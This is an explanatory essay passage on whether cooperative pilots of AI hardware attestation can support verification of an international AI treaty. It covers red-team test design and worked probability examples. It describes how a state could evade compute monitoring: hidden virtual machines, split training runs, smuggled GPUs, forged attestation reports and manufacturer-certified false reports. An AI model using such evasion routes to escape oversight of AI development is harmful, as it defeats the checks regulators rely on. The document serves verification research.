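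The timing tests support only one of attestation's three claims, the chip claim, and only in a weak form: that some GPU of the expected type was available. They give no evidence of which software or AI model was running. The researchers present the tests as an addition to attestation and say they offer no cryptographic proof. The tests would suit a rule that certain chips must stay idle or run only small models, because the regulator could check compliance without knowing anything about the software.

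## Whether cooperative tests are evidence for treaty verification

Some researchers hope that governments will use attestation to verify an international agreement on AI. The chip owner would be a state, or a company with a state's help, and a rival state or an international body would check the reports. The pilots were cooperative demonstrations, and researchers disagree about how much they show about this much harder use.

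Gloria Z presents both sides in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). The essay comes from a fellowship run by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has proposed a treaty restricting AI training. It does not necessarily reflect MIRI's position.

### The case for building on the pilots

Gloria Z argues that treaty verification could grow out of commercial products. A customer's device already requests an attestation report before it sends Apple or WhatsApp any data, and an inspector could make a similar request. Companies pay for these systems because customers want privacy, so governments would not have to persuade them to develop the technology from scratch. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve problems that treaty verification would face, such as extending an enclave across many GPUs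 and letting outsiders audit software without learning trade secrets.

The pilots provide experience that a consumer product does not. Two organisations negotiated what could run, and the work revealed practical obstacles such as slow code review and the loss of speed when an auditor examines a model's internals. A treaty body could reuse the software and plan for these obstacles.

Starting early also has value because hardware takes years to develop and spread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop governance features for chips, and another four years before enough chips have them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise warns that some of the research can't be rushed later because its steps must be done in sequence.

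Daley, an AI researcher at Canada's Western University, describes a precedent from nuclear arms control in *Proving the Negative* (2026). The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so joint technical work can come before political agreement. Daley considers the precedent imperfect because the group could rely on existing arms-control institutions, and work on AI verification is unlikely to have two decades.

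Some optimism about treaties has little to do with the pilots. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with serious effort. One scheme it describes would need purpose-built verification hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified. The pilots used commercial chips in ordinary data centres, so their success is not evidence that this scheme would work.

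### The case against relying on them

Ansari rates attestation of AI workloads as still needing research and development before it is good enough for governance. In the same ratings, remote attestation is a near-term prospect on commercial equipment but needs more research if it has to resist a state with physical access. Ansari considers workload attestation a strong fit for domestic regulation and industry self-regulation but rates it lower for treaties.

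Another monitoring method shows why a good result with cooperative operators may not hold when operators try to evade detection. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari reports that these reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in those tests were not trying to disguise the training. Nobody has systematically measured the accuracy when operators make training look like other work, and it could be far lower.

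A state could also study the defences before choosing how to cheat. The success of a pilot in which nobody cheats doesn't show how the system would respond to the method the state chose.

Gloria Z adds that companies have little reason to prepare for a state that wants to cheat. Commercial products guard against dishonest operators trying to save money or collect data. A state might have access to the data centre before anyone installs the chips, influence over the chip makers, and a large intelligence service. Staff under commercial pressure may also postpone updates or ignore revoked keys, and Gloria Z would look for such neglect first if trying to cheat.

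*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six ways to verify compliance. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues take a similar view of the present technology, expecting that states could probably get around all three technical methods until research makes substantial progress. But they list pilot programmes alongside adversarial testing as ways to make that progress, because a red team, a group hired to attack a system, needs a working one to test.

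The objection goes too far if it requires a system that nobody can break. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard. Even a state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, although it might plant a fault in all of them at the factory. A state that wants to stay in the treaty must also avoid detection for as long as it cheats. If each month of secret training carried a 10 per cent risk of discovery, the state would have about a 28 per cent chance of getting through a year undetected. However, a cooperative test can't establish whether the monthly risk is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

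### A worked example: what a pass is worth

Suppose an analyst has no opinion about whether a verification system resists cheating, and so puts the chance at 50 per cent. Out of 200 such systems, 100 would then be resistant and 100 weak. Nobody attacks the systems in a cooperative pilot, so weak ones succeed as often as resistant ones. If 95 of each kind succeed and the rest fail for ordinary reasons such as a network fault, 95 of the 190 successes are resistant systems, and a successful pilot leaves the analyst's estimate at 50 per cent.

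Now suppose a red team attacks all 200. It wrongly reports breaks in five of the resistant systems and passes the other 95. It also misses the flaw in 30 of the weak ones. Of the 125 systems that pass, 95 (76 per cent) are resistant.

A cooperative pilot can still be strong evidence that a design is feasible. In a hypothetical case where 95 per cent of workable designs succeed in a pilot but only 5 per cent of unworkable ones do, a success would raise an analyst's confidence that the design is workable from 50 to 95 per cent.

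| Test | Question | Chance of passing if the answer is yes | Chance of passing if the answer is no | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative pilot | Does the system resist cheating? | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Adversarial test | Does the system resist cheating? | 95% | 30% | 76% |
| Cooperative pilot | Is the design workable? | 95% | 5% | 95% |

A test result should change the analyst's mind only if it is more likely when one answer is true than when the other is. A cooperative pilot may provide slightly more evidence of resistance than the first row suggests, because careless engineering can cause both security flaws and ordinary crashes. If weak systems succeeded in 90 per cent of pilots instead of 95, a success would raise confidence in resistance to 51 per cent.

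An adversarial test can be nearly as uninformative if the red team is poor. If the team missed the flaw in 80 per cent of weak systems, a pass would raise confidence only to 54 per cent. Confidence after a pass also depends on the starting opinion. At the rates in the table, a rival government that initially gave the system a 10 per cent chance of being resistant would reach 26 per cent after one pass. A second pass would raise that to about 53 per cent, but only if the second team worked independently rather than repeating the first team's attacks.

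Finding a break is much more informative than a pass. At the rates in the table, a break would lower the analyst's confidence from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. Researchers with physical access have already produced such results for one component, having undermined the attestation of current server processors.

### Chips and runs that nobody declares

Even unbreakable attestation would describe only the chips that send reports. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an earlier paper by Baker, therefore sets two separate goals for inspectors. They must check that the chips at declared sites have the required features and that the state doesn't have many chips at undeclared sites. The pilots all involved machines whose location and purpose everyone knew.

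Undeclared computing can take place inside a declared data centre. Gloria Z points out that a host could run another model in a second virtual machine next to the attested one. The first machine's report would remain true. If 1 per cent of the capacity of 10,000 GPUs went undetected, and each GPU performed 10^15 operations per second, the hidden share would reach the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, 10^24 operations, in about 116 days. Inspectors could compare declared work with the building's power use and network traffic, but Gloria Z says nobody yet has a settled design for limiting the unexplained remainder this tightly.

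A state could also split one large training run into many that look harmless. Ansari cites an analysis in which the training of BLOOM, a language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory appear as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations. Each run might have a valid report, and a treaty threshold between those two figures would fail to catch the training unless somebody connected the runs.

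Attestation can do less about hidden data centres, and the chips to fill them can be obtained. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $32,000 each, that would be 5,000 GPUs. If they all ended up in one cluster and ran at the speed in Gloria Z's example, they could perform 10^24 operations in a little over two days. A real cluster would be slower, and the smugglers may have had many separate customers, but a small amount of missing hardware is clearly enough to matter.

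Finding such sites requires other methods. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) reviews several, including satellite images, suppliers' records and tracking a random sample of chips from factory to destruction. But satellites can miss a well-disguised or underground site, suppliers can forge documents, and tracking is hard to apply to chips already sold.

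Attestation can make this search easier, because inspectors can check the makers' records against the chips that respond to a challenge and ask about any recorded chips that don't. This comparison would miss any chip that isn't in the records.

### Chip makers under a rival's law

Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American companies, so a government that joined a treaty with the United States would have to consider whether the US government could secretly order one of them to certify a false report. Even an honest company might have to obey. How serious this risk is depends on which country is checking the other, as the following cases for a US-China treaty show.

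| Who checks | Whose data centre | Maker of the chips | Main danger for the party checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | American | American | One government can direct both the chip owner and the chip maker |
| United States | Chinese | American | The chip owner attacks the hardware without the maker's help |
| United States | Chinese | Chinese | One government can direct both the chip owner and the chip maker |

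The first case would cover most of the computing power at stake. About three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance is in the United States and about 15 per cent is in China, according to figures Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI. China would therefore have to judge most of the other side's compliance from signatures that ultimately depend on American companies. As Chinese companies made more of their own AI chips, the United States would face the same problem.

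In the second case, China might also fear that the United States would have a maker revoke the certificates of China's compliant chips, so that they failed attestation. Ansari describes similar resistance to chips that a foreign authority could switch off remotely. Revocation would not stop the chips from working, but it could keep China from using them if the treaty prohibited chips without valid reports.

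A distrustful state would not take the makers' word that they had kept no spare keys, and inspecting the factory would help only those who trusted the inspectors. Gloria Z considers the makers' control of the keys the biggest open question about attestation for treaties, and recommends moving towards chip designs that anyone can examine. OpenTitan and Caliptra are among the open designs for security components, but a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

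An American regulator checking an American company would not have this problem with Nvidia, because the U.S. government has authority over both companies. The pilots are therefore more relevant to domestic rules than to a treaty between rivals, which is consistent with Ansari's ratings.

Another approach avoids relying on the AI chip's own signature. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper hosted by MIRI, proposes adding monitoring equipment to existing data centres, using parts already on the market. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot of this kind that it is building, which combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of H200s. The working paper's design requires physical security, so the parties would still have to agree on who guards the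 equipment.

### Tests that would count

A test of how a system performs against a hostile chip owner should put the red team in the owner's place. The team should have the servers in its own building for months and receive spare chips that it may destroy, because a state could afford to lose some. The organisers should then ask inspectors to examine the machines without telling them which ones were attacked. If the red team forged a report but the inspectors found the damage, the system might still meet Ansari's standard of tamper evidence.

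The organisers should also declare the attackers' budget, including money, staff, time and equipment. Finding no break is stronger evidence after 20 specialists have worked for a year than after two people have worked for a week. Ansari divides attackers into commercial actors, well-funded non-state groups, and states. A system that withstood attackers with a commercial budget would have passed a useful test for domestic regulation, but the result would not show that it could withstand a state.

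Organisers can also measure the red team's skill. In the worked example, the value of a pass depended on the rate at which the red team missed weak systems, which was set at 30 per cent. Organisers could estimate this rate by planting known faults in some machines and counting how many the team missed. The estimate would be too low if planted faults were easier to find than real ones.

A separate exercise should test the people who read the reports. The organisers would draw lots before each of, say, 100 runs to decide whether the operator cheats, and the verifying team would judge every run without knowing the result. The honest runs are needed to count false accusations, since a team that accused the operator every time would catch every cheat. If the team caught all of 20 cheating runs, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.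 Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 cheating runs without a miss. Both limits would apply only to the kinds of cheating the organisers included.

Rival parties should carry out some of the attacks, because a government is unlikely to accept a rival's assurance that the rival's own system is sound. Baker and colleagues suggest that intelligence agencies could take part, or that NIST could hold a contest. Agencies have the skills, but may prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it later. A rival agency's report that it found no flaws would therefore be weaker evidence than the same report from a team that is paid for each flaw it reports.

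Failures have to be published along with successes. Suppose a company commissions five independent adversarial tests and announces only that one of them found no break. At the rates in the worked example, a weak system would pass at least one of five tests 83 per cent of the time, so the announcement would raise confidence to only 55 per cent instead of 76. Daley recommends agreeing beforehand on which attacks to consider, disclosing the funding, having others repeat the tests and reporting the uncertainty. For sensitive work, a panel that both sides trust could release the conclusions but keep the methods secret, so that others don't learn how to cheat.

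The parties should decide what counts as a pass before the results arrive. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number depended only partly on seismology, and also reflected how much doubt a government would accept. Opponents of a ban could also point out that an explosion might be muffled in a large underground cavity, which was possible but difficult. Opponents of an AI treaty will likewise always be able to name an attack that the red team did not try. A standard such as "detect an undeclared run of 10^24 operations within 30 days, nine times out of ten" would give both sides something definite to test. The time limit is important because, as Daley notes, finding a prohibited model after its owner has trained and copied it is too late to serve as a warning.

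### The nearest thing to such a test

No known published test of AI attestation meets all these conditions. The research organisation FAR.AI still lists how to evaluate verification against evasion and spoofing among the topics for its *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the closest project, which is only starting. The 18-month plan is to install monitoring equipment on two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. It combines attestation with measurements of power and network traffic. The institute will direct a red team whose planned attacks include false attestation reports, falsified power readings, hidden network channels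 and physical tampering.

| Condition | Lucid's plan |
|---|---|
| Attackers hold the hardware | The institute that hosts the servers also directs the attacks |
| Declared budget | The project lasts 18 months, but Lucid gives no budget for the attackers |
| Hidden cheating trials | Lucid will not see the attack plan in advance, but describes no random mix of honest and dishonest runs |
| Rival parties | The red team is independent of Lucid, but no rival state takes part |
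| Published failures | Both sides will agree on rules for publication before testing, and negative results are included |

Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. That margin may be reasonable for 16 GPUs, but it would be too loose for a large site. If the errors all went in the same direction, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could hide the work of 1,000. At the speed in Gloria Z's example, those 1,000 GPUs would perform 10^24 operations in under 12 days.

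Lucid says that the system is not good enough for a treaty and can't detect undeclared chips, and that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is still an unsolved problem. Within those limits, the project could provide evidence that the cooperative pilots lack. Planting a few faults in the servers without telling the red team would show how reliable a pass is.
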